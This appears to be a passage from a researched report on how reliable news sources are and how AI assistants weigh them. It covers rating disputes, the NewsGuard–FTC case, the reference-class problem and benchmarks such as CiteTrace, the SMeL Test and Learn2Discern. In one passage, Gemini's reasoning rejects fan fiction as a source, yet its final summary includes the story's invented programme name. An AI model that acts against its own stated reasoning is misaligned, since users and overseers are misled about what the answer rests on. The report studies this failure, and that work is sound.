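impact per user = (sum of views × effect per view) ÷ number of users

with about 233 million American users.

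Links that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as false or misleading got 8.7 million views, about 0.3 per cent of all views of vaccine links. Researchers estimated that these links lowered the average user's intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points, while unflagged links that encouraged doubt lowered it by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much. The unflagged stories were less persuasive but far more widely seen (MIT Sloan, 2024). If each view had less effect, the unflagged stories must have had more than 46 times as many views, or at least 400 million.

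A Chicago Tribune story reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination and that the authorities were investigating. It got nearly 55 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. Most rating companies rate the Tribune highly, and nothing in its headline was false. But worried readers lacked the denominator, which was the several million Americans who had already had a first dose when the doctor's death became news.

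The figure of 46 is based on what people said they intended to do after seeing stories in an experiment, and many of them may have acted differently. It also leaves out memes and videos that didn't link to a website. Fact-checkers examine only a small share of what circulates, so some of the effect may have come from unflagged stories that were false. According to ScienceAlert, though, the unflagged stories came largely from credible mainstream outlets, so undetected falsehoods probably account for only a small part of the gap. An assistant that used only highly rated outlets would have avoided most of the flagged links but still repeated the story about the doctor.

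### Are reliability ratings political?

Conservatives have long complained that companies use "unreliable" as a polite word for "right-wing". The Media Research Center, a conservative group, has repeatedly compared NewsGuard's scores for outlets on the left and right. In its 2023 review, left-leaning outlets averaged about 91 out of 100 and right-leaning ones about 65.

A gap like this could come from biased raters or from real differences between the outlets, and we can't tell which from the averages. Suppose that 10 per cent of left-wing sites and 30 per cent of right-wing sites repeatedly publish falsehoods. A fair rater would fail right-wing sites at three times the rate of left-wing ones, but a biased rater could produce the same result even if the two groups were equally accurate.

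One way to separate the explanations is to change who rates the news sites. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, a Nature study of 9,000 politically active Twitter users, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one before the 2020 US election. Twitter later suspended the pro-Trump accounts 4.4 times as often. The pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This held when panels of ordinary people with equal numbers from each party rated the sites, and even when only Republicans did. Seven other datasets, from 16 countries, showed similar patterns.

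The ratings from Republican-only panels are the strongest part of this evidence, because hostility to conservatives can't easily explain them. Pennycook and Rand, both on Mosleh's team, had earlier tested the method on 60 news sites. Politically balanced ratings from ordinary people correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted those outlets more than hyperpartisan or fake sites.

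Still, the panels measured trust, and people tend to trust outlets they have heard of. An accurate but obscure site, whether conservative or socialist, would do badly with such a panel. An overall pattern also doesn't prove that any particular outlet got a fair score. Ad Fontes's balanced panels, for example, rated Fox News and Common Dreams about the same, while the professional fact-checkers trusted Common Dreams far less.

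The evidence therefore supports an asymmetry in the United States in recent years, at least among the sites people share on social media. It doesn't justify judging a site's accuracy by its politics. Language models may be doing this, given their mistakes about right-leaning sites in Loru and colleagues' tests.

### Wikipedia's source list

Critics make the same charge against Wikipedia's list of perennial sources, pointing out that it rates CNN generally reliable and Fox News generally unreliable on politics. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and left it in 2002, called in 2025 for an end to source blacklists, arguing that an encyclopedia can't be neutral if it shuts out most conservative media. That October, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts the site, with questions about ideological bias, including some about the list.

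Wikipedia's defenders reply that editors judge outlets on their record of fact-checking and fabrication, and that anyone can read the discussions. Editors have also deprecated left-wing outlets, including Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone, and they list the Wall Street Journal, whose opinion pages are conservative, as generally reliable. The Wikimedia Foundation leaves these decisions to the volunteer editors, who still use the list.

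Sanger's argument is weak as a criticism of individual ratings, because neutrality doesn't require citing a source that makes things up. It is stronger as a criticism of coverage. If most of the approved outlets lean the same way, articles can be accurate in every sentence and still miss true stories that only the excluded outlets reported, much as the reader of the drug news misses most of the failed trials.

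### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

The dispute over NewsGuard has reached the courts. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has been investigating whether advertisers and their agencies illegally agreed to keep ads away from certain publishers, using shared lists of sites that were not "brand safe". In May 2025 it demanded records from NewsGuard, which sells ratings to advertisers. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages. In January 2026 it petitioned the FTC to drop the demand, and in February it sued the agency.

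NewsGuard argues that the government is punishing it for its opinions. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, wrote in 2024 that the company had "led collusive ad-boycotts" and "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are public and apolitical, and that outlets across the political spectrum have complained about their scores. The complaint it filed (NewsGuard, 2026) also quotes a Supreme Court opinion that it isn't the government's job to "un-bias" private speech.

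The FTC says its investigation of NewsGuard is ordinary antitrust work. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson argues that the FTC can't have singled it out for its ratings, because NewsGuard was one of 17 organisations with outstanding demands, including advertising agencies and trade associations that don't rate news. He describes his earlier remarks as statements of enforcement priorities, and notes that NewsGuard didn't claim to have changed anything it publishes. NewsGuard did say that its legal costs had exceeded 28 per cent of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation, but Ferguson considers such costs a normal part of an inquiry.

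The FTC has since got much of what it wanted from the advertising agencies. In September 2025 it let two of the largest, Omnicom and Interpublic, merge on a condition that NewsGuard says effectively bars Omnicom from using its ratings. The action the FTC (2026) announced on 15 April ended in a settlement with three more agencies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The Washington Times (2026) describes the settlement as a promise not to collude in using ratings firms, but the terms that the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker quotes seem broader. The agencies may not steer money according to "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" unless an advertiser explicitly asks for it. The two sides more or less disagree about whether a judgement that news is true or false is a viewpoint, and this wording treats it as one.

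The FTC then withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records. It also withdrew its demand for those of Media Matters, a left-wing media watchdog that had already won a court order against the FTC, as the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker also records. NewsGuard continued its case because the merger condition still stands. A district judge refused to suspend the condition because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. At the hearing on 6 October 2026, its lawyer argued that "the First Amendment restrains governmental actors and protects private ones", according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). The judges pressed him on what harm the company had suffered, and they do not appear to have ruled by early December.

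Neither side needs to prove whether the ratings are accurate to win. Advertisers could collude illegally using fair scores, and the First Amendment also protects unfair scores.

In July 2026 the FTC also asked for public comments on a proposed policy statement about the accuracy of AI systems. Masnick (2026), in *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke*, writes that Ferguson presents the policy as a matter of "objectivity and accuracy" but really wants the power to punish AI companies for answers he considers left-wing. Under such a policy, a company whose assistant prefers highly rated sources might have to defend the ratings as well as the answers.

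## Why does the same source deserve different trust on different questions?

A news site may deserve more trust on some questions than on others, which a single rating can't capture even if it is perfectly fair. The site's reliability varies with the subject, the period, the section of the publication and the type of claim. Users also need more reliability when a mistake would do them more harm. That harm depends on the user's situation rather than the source, so an assistant can judge a site's reliability well and still misjudge the harm, or the reverse.

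### A forum with two subjects

Suppose that 60 per cent of the answers on a forum are about software, and 90 per cent of those are right. The other 40 per cent are about medicine, and only 40 per cent of those are right. The forum's overall reliability is

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.70

This figure isn't accurate for either subject, so relying on it will lead programmers to distrust good answers and patients to trust bad ones.

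On a yes-or-no question, relying on the forum's average accuracy can even shift an assistant's estimate in the wrong direction. If the forum's medical answers are right 40 per cent of the time, whether the true answer is "yes" or "no", then a "yes" from the forum is weak evidence for "no". An assistant that assumed 70 per cent accuracy would more than double the odds of "yes" (0.70/0.30) when it should cut them by a third (0.40/0.60).

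The forum's average can also change when its accuracy on each subject doesn't. If medical answers grow to 60 per cent of the total, the average drops to 0.60. Averages can even rank a worse forum above a better one, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose a second forum is right 85 per cent of the time on software and 35 per cent on medicine, both lower than the first forum's rates. If 95 per cent of its answers are about software, its average is 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.35, or about 0.83, which is higher than the first forum's, so a company that rated forums by their averages would recommend the worse one to everybody.

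### How narrow should the comparison be?

Even if an assistant keeps a separate accuracy figure for each subject, the figure for medicine is still an average. For example, a 2014 forum post about the dose of a thyroid drug, by a member who says she is a pharmacist, belongs to several groups: forum posts, medical posts, posts about thyroid drugs, posts by pharmacists and old posts. Each group may have a different accuracy. This is the reference class problem, in which the probability someone gives to a single case depends on which of its many groups they count it in.

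Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, raise a similar problem for reliabilism, which in its most widely discussed form holds that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes there is a maple near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happened only once, so they have no success rate. Only types of process have one, and these events belong to any number of types. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable, and recognising a maple by its leaves is more reliable. Identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction is generally unreliable, but Smith's process belongs to that type too, because a window is a solid obstruction.

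A reliabilist needs a rule for choosing which type of belief-forming process to assess. Conee and Feldman require the rule to be principled, to give plausible verdicts, and not to be another theory of justification under a new name. Broad types give poor verdicts, because a glance is enough to see a tree in the garden but not to count its leaves.

Very narrow types fail too. Conee and Feldman imagine that Jones believes, for no good reason, that the magic number for elms is nine. He counts the distinctive notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves that look exactly like that, the narrowest type, forming this exact belief from this exact sight, is perfectly reliable, even though Jones relied on numerology. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

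The problem also applies to reading the news. Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, imagines learning from The Onion that Barack Obama is president. Believing things because The Onion printed them is highly unreliable, while believing things because a newspaper printed them is very reliable. Believing that Obama is president was also very reliable, at least in 2012. So an assistant would trust the page if it classified The Onion as a newspaper, but not if it identified the page as The Onion's.

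Weatherson adds that a belief can be the end of several processes of different lengths. Someone may be good at walking from a New York subway station to a friend's flat but bad at catching the flight to New York. When he reaches the flat, he completes both a short, reliable journey and a long, unreliable one. The same is often true of news. A reporter may copy a press release accurately, which makes the last step reliable, but the story is still no more reliable than the press release.

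Bishop argues that some version of the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification, because anyone who trusts a method for its track record has to say which track record matters. Conee (2013) replies in *The specificity of the generality problem* that some theories avoid it. An assistant faces the problem whichever of them is right, because track records are most of the evidence it has about a source.

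The assistant has an easier task than the reliabilist because it only needs a good estimate of whether the next claim is true, not the one type that settles whether a belief is justified. To make that estimate, it has to balance how relevant a group of past claims is against how many of them someone has checked. Suppose someone has checked 1,000 of the forum's answers, 400 of them on medicine. Those 400 give the forum's accuracy on medicine to within about 5 percentage points. If only ten of them are about thyroid drugs, the margin for that group is about 30 points.

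Statisticians often deal with this by blending the two groups. Say that eight of the ten thyroid answers were right, and that the assistant treats the medical average as worth another 20 answers, of which eight were right. Its estimate for thyroid drugs is then

(8 + 8) ÷ (10 + 20) = 0.53

The choice of 20 is a judgement about how much thyroid drugs are likely to differ from the rest of medicine. The philosophical problem therefore remains in the choice of weight, but that choice matters less as people check more answers.

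### Outlets with more than one rating

Wikipedia's editors have had to make these distinctions in practice, and their list of sources gives several outlets more than one verdict.

| Source | Where editors trust it more | Where editors trust it less |
|---|---|---|
| New York Post | Entertainment (marginally reliable) | Everything else (generally unreliable) |
| Fox News | Other subjects, and local Fox stations | Politics and science (generally unreliable) |
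| CNET, a technology site | Before October 2020 (generally reliable) | Since November 2022 (generally unreliable) |
| Anti-Defamation League | Hate groups and extremism in the United States | The Israeli–Palestinian conflict |
| Al Jazeera | Most news | The Arab–Israeli conflict, and Qatar's interests |

How much to trust a CNET article depends on when it was published. Red Ventures bought CNET in 2020, and for the next two years the editors disagreed about whether it was still reliable. From November 2022 it published AI-generated articles with many factual errors. An assistant that learned CNET's reputation from older text would trust those articles too much, while one that knew only the latest rating would wrongly reject a sound review from 2015.

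The rating for a single subject can also change. In 2010 editors considered Fox News biased but generally reliable. They withdrew that rating for politics and science in 2020, called the network marginally reliable on those subjects in 2022, and had lowered its rating again by June 2024.

Some of the differences come from a source's interests. Qatar funds Al Jazeera, so the network has a reason to slant its coverage of Qatar but hardly any to slant its coverage of an election in Peru. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, links to aljazeera.com from before 2011 led to an unrelated publication, Al Jazeera Magazine. An assistant that rates sources by web address would give both publications the same score.

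Editors accept the hate symbol database of the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, as evidence that a symbol exists and for simple facts about it, but not for the symbol's history. They also downgraded the League as a source on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, a decision that the League condemned and more than 40 Jewish organisations criticised.

### What a source can prove about itself

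A source that is useless on most questions may be the best one available for questions about itself. The manifesto that Russell and Einstein signed in 1955 is better evidence of what they demanded than any encyclopedia's summary. Clara's story is the only authority on what happens to her. If a user asks what budget Clara remembers reading about, the right answer is $9.5 billion, not $11 billion.

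Taken literally, Ahdritz and Kleiman's rule would stop an assistant from answering either question, because the assistant would have to ignore manifestos and fan fiction altogether. They presumably meant it only for questions about the world outside the text. But people often ask assistants for plot summaries, so the rule needs an exception for questions about the text itself.

Wikipedia's editors already trust the same source differently on different questions. Their perennial sources list bars citing Occupy Democrats for facts but allows citing it for its own opinions.

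A source's authority about itself is limited. A manifesto is good evidence of what its author demands in public, weaker evidence of the author's motives, and very weak evidence that the grievances are real. If it is unsigned, readers can't tell whose demands they are. A company's website is a good source for the name of its chief executive but a poor one for whether its product is safe, even though both are facts about the company. That is why Wikipedia's exception for self-description covers only uncontroversial statements.

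### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose that a user is deciding whether to act on a claim. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, G what she gains by acting if it is true, and L what she loses by acting if it is false. If doing nothing costs her nothing, acting is worthwhile on average when

pG − (1 − p)L > 0

which rearranges to

p > L ÷ (L + G)

A cook who tries an unfamiliar recipe might get a better or worse dinner than usual. If the loss equals the gain, L = G and the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong figure for a drug dose does 19 times as much harm as the right one does good, L = 19G and the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95.

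A source that is right 90 per cent of the time is therefore good enough for the cook but not for the patient, although it is equally accurate for both. The American newspapers in Maier's survey would be borderline for the dose, even though their individual claims were probably right about 19 times in 20. The threshold applies to the probability that the claim is true, though, so a weak source may still be enough if other evidence supports the claim.

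The threshold can differ even between two answers to the same question. Suppose a web page says a wild mushroom is edible. If the reader eats it, she stands to gain a meal if the page is right and lose her life if it is wrong. If L is 999 times G, the threshold is 0.999. If the page instead says the mushroom is poisonous and she throws it away, she stands to save her life if the page is right and lose a meal if it is wrong. L and G swap values, so the threshold is 0.001. She should therefore act on the page's warning even if the page isn't reliable enough for her to act on its reassurance.

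An assistant often doesn't know what the user will do with the answer. A question about the maximum dose of paracetamol could come from a patient, a nurse or a novelist. Rating systems usually judge the stakes by the subject instead. Google's guidelines for the people who evaluate its search results, for example, set apart "your money or your life" topics, such as health and finance.

Wikipedia's editors also trust a source more on some questions than on others. They never allow generally unreliable sources for information about living people, whom a false claim could harm. On their perennial sources list, they rate the website Science-Based Medicine as generally reliable, but they don't count it as a peer-reviewed publication under Wikipedia's stricter rule for medical claims.

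### Ten subjects and six types of source

CiteTrace, a dataset from May 2026, grades the sources that AI assistants cite according to their subject. It uses 11,200 questions, on topics from medicine and law to cooking and bicycles, from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Over 15 days in March and April, each question went to ten models with web search, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity.

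The 112,000 responses contained about 1.27 million citations. The team's software could read the cited page for 63 per cent of them. Discarding fragments such as bare code left 761,495 citations, each pairing a sentence from an answer with the page it cited.

GPT-4o mini then sorted every page into one of ten subjects and one of six types of source. Each combination has a source suitability score from 1 to 5, which measures whether that type of source is credible enough for the subject. A citation fails if it scores 1 or 2. Five of the ten subjects appear below.

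| Subject | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Code and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

A forum gets the lowest score on medicine and the highest on code, where it outranks official documentation. The team's reason is that programmers treat communities such as Stack Overflow as the working authority on code. The scores also reflect how much harm a mistake could do. Blogs get 4 on everyday life and 2 on finance partly because a bad tip about removing stains does less damage than a bad tip about pensions. An assistant therefore can't tell from a score alone how accurate a type of source is or how much a mistake would matter.

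The team first set the scores itself, then asked 100 experts, ten per subject, to rate the six types of source in their own field. The experts' average ratings correlated with the team's scores at 0.94 and always differed from them by less than two points. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts agreed with one another at 0.98 for medicine and 0.895 for everyday life.

Those two figures describe the average of ten raters, which is always steadier than one person's opinion. If R is the agreement for the average, the agreement for a single rater is

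R ÷ (10 − 9R)

This gives 0.83 for medicine but only 0.46 for everyday life, so individual experts disagreed a good deal about everyday sources.

Nobody checked whether the low-scoring sources were less accurate, and some audits of encyclopedias and forums suggest that the six types are too broad. Wikipedia and Reddit are both in the "wiki or forum" column, so a Wikipedia article about a drug gets 1, although Kräenbring and colleagues found such articles highly accurate. The breast cancer mailing list would also get 1, even though its members quickly corrected errors. Stack Overflow gets 5, although Zhang and colleagues found possible faults in its code examples.

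### What the assistants cited

Overall, 27.1 per cent of the citations failed on suitability. The rate was 38.3 per cent for pages about medicine, law and finance, and 21.1 per cent for the other seven subjects.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring itself. In three of the seven other subjects (everyday life, shopping and travel, and social and professional matters), no type of source scores below 3, so a citation can't fail. Leaving those three out raises the failure rate for the other four to about 31 per cent. Medicine and law also have three failing types of source each, while code has one. The higher rate on health and money therefore reflects stricter standards at least as much as worse choices by the assistants. Strict standards are reasonable where mistakes can do serious harm, but they mean the higher rate doesn't show that assistants search more carelessly when someone asks about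 an illness.

The missing pages could move the result in either direction. Forums and blogs blocked the team's software most often, and these are the pages most likely to fail. But the software also couldn't read PDFs, which include many official reports and research papers.

CiteTrace also measures fidelity, which is whether the cited page supports the sentence in the answer. GPT-4o mini judged this, and 30.6 per cent of citations failed, mostly because it couldn't find the claim on the page at all. The model's verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators in about 90 per cent of 200 test cases.

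The two measures can come apart. Asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku 4.5 cited a fitness app's blog, which supported the sentence almost word for word. The citation passed on fidelity and got the lowest score for suitability. GPT-5 did the opposite when someone asked about the claim that 99 per cent of people infected with COVID-19 have no significant illness. It wrote that about 99.4 per cent of them did not die, and cited an archived page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. CiteTrace gives the page top marks for suitability but counts the claim as fabricated, because 99.4 per cent appears nowhere on it. Yet the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, and

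1 − 921,000 ÷ 146,600,000 = 0.994

So the model had calculated correctly and cited the source of its numbers. One example can't show how common this is, but if the judge treated other calculations the same way, 30.6 per cent is too high.

The companies' overall results show the same contrast as these two citations. Anthropic's models had the lowest failure rate on fidelity (12.9 per cent) and one of the highest on suitability (31.3 per cent). OpenAI's had the highest on fidelity (43.8 per cent) and the lowest on suitability (11.7 per cent). GPT-5 took 42 per cent of its citations from official bodies and 5 per cent from blogs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 12 per cent from official bodies and about a third from blogs.

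The difference in suitability is easier to trust than the difference in fidelity, because the team didn't collect sentences the same way for every company. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, it took the last two sentences before each citation marker. For Anthropic, it used each citation's "cited_text" field. If that field holds words from the page rather than the model's own sentence, nearly every citation will match its source. In that case, one would expect near-copies like the one of the fitness blog.

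The search tool probably influences suitability more than the model does. When the team compared the models' average scores, 96 per cent of the variance lay between companies, and models from the same company usually share a search tool. Perplexity's reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, failed on fidelity about half as often as its simpler one (18 per cent against 34) but did no better on suitability. The team says it can't separate the effects of search and model. The 96 per cent is also a share of a small total, because the model explains only about 4 per cent of the variation in suitability between citations.

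In CiteTrace's results for the worst model, a version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 96.1 per cent of responses had at least one citation that failed on fidelity, on suitability or on whether the page's purpose suited the question. (Only 5.1 per cent of all citations failed the third test.) The rate for the best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was 71.3 per cent. CiteTrace's summary says that up to 96 per cent of users encounter at least one misleading citation, but that figure is a share of responses. Elsewhere the team gives the upper figure as 90 per cent, but its results for individual models support 96.

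This measure penalises answers with many citations, since one poor blog among a dozen good sources is enough to fail the whole response. The result is a fair warning to a user who might click on only one link, but it doesn't mean that 96 per cent of the answers were wrong. When the team compared ten models' answers to a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten reached the same conclusion, even though their citations varied enormously in quality.

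### Are general labels useless, then?

A general label such as "trustworthy" can still be useful, even though trust depends on the subject, the date, the type of claim and the stakes. People who rate news sites by different methods broadly agree about which are better, and in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that the ratings reflect an underlying reliability. Their benchmark, Learn2Discern, gives each outlet a single score that applies to all topics. They limited it to news sites because those could plausibly cover many subjects, which a specialised site such as drugs.com could not.

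The forum example gives a rough idea of how much a general label helps. Probability estimates can be scored by the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who knows nothing about the forum and gives every answer a 50 per cent chance of being right scores 0.25. Using the forum's 70 per cent average improves the score to 0.21, and using separate figures for software and medicine improves it further, to 0.15.

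The subject matters less when the average is very high. If a source is right 98 per cent of the time overall, a subject that makes up a tenth of its claims must be at least 80 per cent accurate, because even if everything else were right, the total would be

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98

With its 70 per cent average, the forum could be wrong every time on a subject of the same size. General labels are therefore safest for sources in Ahdritz and Kleiman's top category and least informative for potentially trustworthy ones, where the assistant most needs to consider the subject of the question.

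However, a source with a high average accuracy can still be unreliable on a subject it rarely covers. If only 2 per cent of its claims concern that subject, all of them could be false and the source could still be right 98 per cent of the time. Al Jazeera can therefore deserve its good general rating even if its coverage of Qatar needs a warning.

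## Do AI assistants act on what they know about sources?

An assistant can know that an encyclopedia is more reliable than a short story and still copy its answer from the story. Language models' ratings of news sites match experts' ratings moderately well, but a rating only helps the user if it affects the answer. To test whether models act on what they know about sources, several experiments give a model a claim along with its source and record how the model responds.

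### The SMeL Test's three tasks

Ahdritz and Kleiman ran the SMeL Test on models from the first half of 2025, which are now several generations old. In each task, they gave the model one or two relevant documents mixed with unrelated web pages, each with its web address. They prompted the model to judge the quality of its sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

In the first task, the only document that answers the question is a 4chan post, a piece of fan fiction or an unattributed text, and the model should write "I don't know". In the second task, a reliable source (Britannica, the New York Times or Wikipedia) and an unreliable one give slightly different figures, and the model should give the reliable source's figure.

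In the third task, the model summarizes a subject from two documents, each containing a fact that the other lacks. A second language model then compares the summary with the documents. The summary counts as an error if it includes the unreliable document's fact. The second and third tasks also include Reddit among the unreliable sources.

The table gives error rates in per cent for six of the models, averaged over the sources or pairs of sources in each task. The last four are reasoning models.

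| Model | One dubious source | Two sources in conflict | Summary: Reddit's fact | Summary: fact from the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 20.3 | 70.6 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 93.4 | 19.7 | 87.0 | 60.9 |
| o3-mini | 98.7 | 4.2 | 69.2 | 25.0 |
| o4-mini | 97.4 | 3.5 | 73.3 | 31.2 |
| o3 | 99.7 | 5.4 | 72.5 | 47.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 9.3 | 62.6 | 10.0 |

When given a single dubious source, most models repeated its figure more than 90 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 did slightly better with unattributed texts (83 per cent), as did a small Llama model with 4chan (89 per cent). Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, repeating 37 per cent of the figures from 4chan, 47 per cent from unattributed texts and 71 per cent from fan fiction.

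The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. "Less trustworthy" is a comparison, and in this task no other document covers the subject. The prompt also instructs the model to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer, which isn't quite the same as distrusting the only document that has one. A model could reasonably follow the prompt by using the best evidence available. That is a fair defence for repeating a 4chan post, but it hardly justifies repeating a short story, which is fiction.

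The models did far better when two sources disagreed. Even GPT-4o was wrong only 20 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random, so it clearly favoured the better source. The four reasoning models were wrong 3.5 to 9.3 per cent of the time. Gemini had the highest rate of the four, partly because it sometimes answered "I don't know", which counts as an error in this task.

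Some of the remaining errors came from the order of the documents. When Wikipedia contradicted Reddit, GPT-4o was roughly 22 percentage points less accurate if Wikipedia came first. Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite bias, favouring whichever document came earlier. Order made little difference to o3-mini's accuracy.

Every model included dubious facts in its summaries. Ahdritz and Kleiman write that reasoning models did much better across all three tasks, but their figures for o3 don't fit that. When given a single dubious source, o3 did no better than GPT-4o, and in its summaries it used facts from 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed texts considerably more often than GPT-4o did.

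### Is it an error to use a fact from Reddit?

The summary scores depend heavily on the Reddit pairs. Gemini's average error rate for summaries is 23 per cent with them and 10 per cent without them. GPT-4o's rate is 41 per cent with them and 31 per cent without them.

The scoring also doesn't account for attribution. A summary with the line "according to a Reddit user, the agency has 40 offices" would count as an error just like one that gave the figure without a source, although readers of the first can tell how much to trust the figure.

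Nothing contradicts the Reddit fact, so the Reddit column measures an assistant's obedience to the prompt more than its judgement. A good assistant might therefore score badly on it.

The last column is a fairer test, particularly for fan fiction, which no factual summary should use. Gemini used the story's invented fact in 7 to 25 per cent of its summaries, depending on which reliable source it also had. The other five models in the table did so in 26 to 85 per cent of theirs. Some of these may be false alarms, since the invented facts are often things one might guess about a government agency, but it would take a great many to explain rates this high.

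### Naming the better source and using it

GPT-4o repeated 99.8 per cent of the figures it found in fan fiction when it had no other source. When a reliable source contradicted the fan fiction, it chose the reliable figure about 74 per cent of the time. So it could usually distinguish the better document from the worse one, but it didn't reject the worse one when that was all it had. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that models don't consistently act on their own stated judgements of quality.

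In the test on real news, the researchers inserted conflicting details, such as the colour of someone's shirt, into 413 pairs of articles. In one example, Gemini was given an article in which Colin Powell wore a yellow shirt and another in which he wore a pink one. It answered "I don't know". When the researchers asked why, it replied that the documents conflicted and that the one from reuters.com was more trustworthy.

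This is a failure to use the better source, but a mild one, because a user who gets no answer about a shirt loses very little. Gemini's error rate on the real news was 24 per cent, and it declined to answer 22 per cent of the time. If nearly all its errors were refusals, it gave the less reliable article's detail only about 2 per cent of the time.

In a second, worse example, Gemini was planning a summary from a Wikipedia-style article and a piece of fan fiction, and wrote in its reasoning that "Fanfiction is creative writing, not a factual source". It planned to use the story only if another document confirmed it, and none did. A draft then mentioned that the agency might run grant programmes, which only the story had suggested, and the final summary included the programme's name from the story. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe this as a common pattern, in which the model writes a sound warning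 and gradually stops following it.

The SMeL Test paper suggests that training may be partly to blame. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, most of it not labeled with its source, so they have to infer the kind of source from the style. Attaching web addresses to the training documents might help. Some small models have been trained this way, but when the paper was written, nobody had run the SMeL Test on a large one.

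### How far does a source move the answer?

The SMeL Test uses only a few sources, and the differences between them are extreme. Learn2Discern, published in July 2026, covers 132 real news sites and measures how much each one changes a model's answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, in nearly 670,000 trials.

Each trial begins with a question that has a numerical answer, such as the ratio of pupils to teachers in Angola in 1984. After the model answers, the prompt attributes a number to a particular news site and asks "What do you think now?" The site's number is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The sites' reliability scores are the combined expert ratings from Lin and colleagues, and the sites include both popular and obscure ones at high and low reliability.

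If P₁ is the model's first answer and P₂ its second, the size of the update is

Δ = |P₁ − P₂|

and source discernment, which means changing one's belief more for a more reliable source, is

ρ(Δ, S)

where S is the site's reliability score and ρ is the Spearman rank correlation. This is 1 if the largest updates always go with the most reliable sites, and 0 if there is no relationship. Suppose that a model first answers 40 pupils per teacher. If it moves to 55 when Reuters says 60, but only to 42 when a conspiracy site says 60, its updates are 15 and 2, and it is being discerning.

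The 13 models scored between 0.02 and 0.06, so a site's reliability made almost no difference to how far they moved. Popularity had about twice as much influence overall (0.07 against 0.03), but both figures are tiny. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to use popularity as a shortcut for trustworthiness.

Larger and newer models were better at judging claims but no better at taking into account who made them. When a site contradicted a correct first answer, GPT-5 kept its answer 92 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 53 per cent. GPT-5 was also the best at moving its answer further when the new number was closer to the truth than its own.

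The formula has a weakness, because it compares updates on questions with very different scales, from percentages to national economic statistics. A model might move 80 per cent of the way towards a good site's number and 20 per cent of the way towards a bad site's. If the good site's number is 10 away from the model's first answer and the bad site's is 100 away, the updates are 8 and 20. The formula would then record a larger update for the worse source, even though the model trusted it much less. These differences in scale could hide a good deal of a model's ability to tell good sources from bad ones.

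A second measure avoids most of this problem. It compares pairs of trials in which two sites gave the same number for the same question, and counts how often the model moved its answer further for the more reliable site. The result was 51 or 52 per cent for every model, where chance would give 50. Ties count as half, which pulls the result towards 50, and they could be common because the model didn't move its answer at all in 48 per cent of trials. But even if half of the comparisons were ties, the model would have moved further for the more reliable site in only 54 per cent of the rest.

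### Bad judgement or unused judgement?

A model could fail this test because it misjudges the sites or because it ignores its own judgement of them. To separate these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues used a prompt that makes the model rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before it answers again.

The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the expert scores, so the models misjudged many sites but weren't guessing. Their updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.089 with the expert scores. On these figures, the models know only roughly which sites are reliable and make only partial use of what they know.

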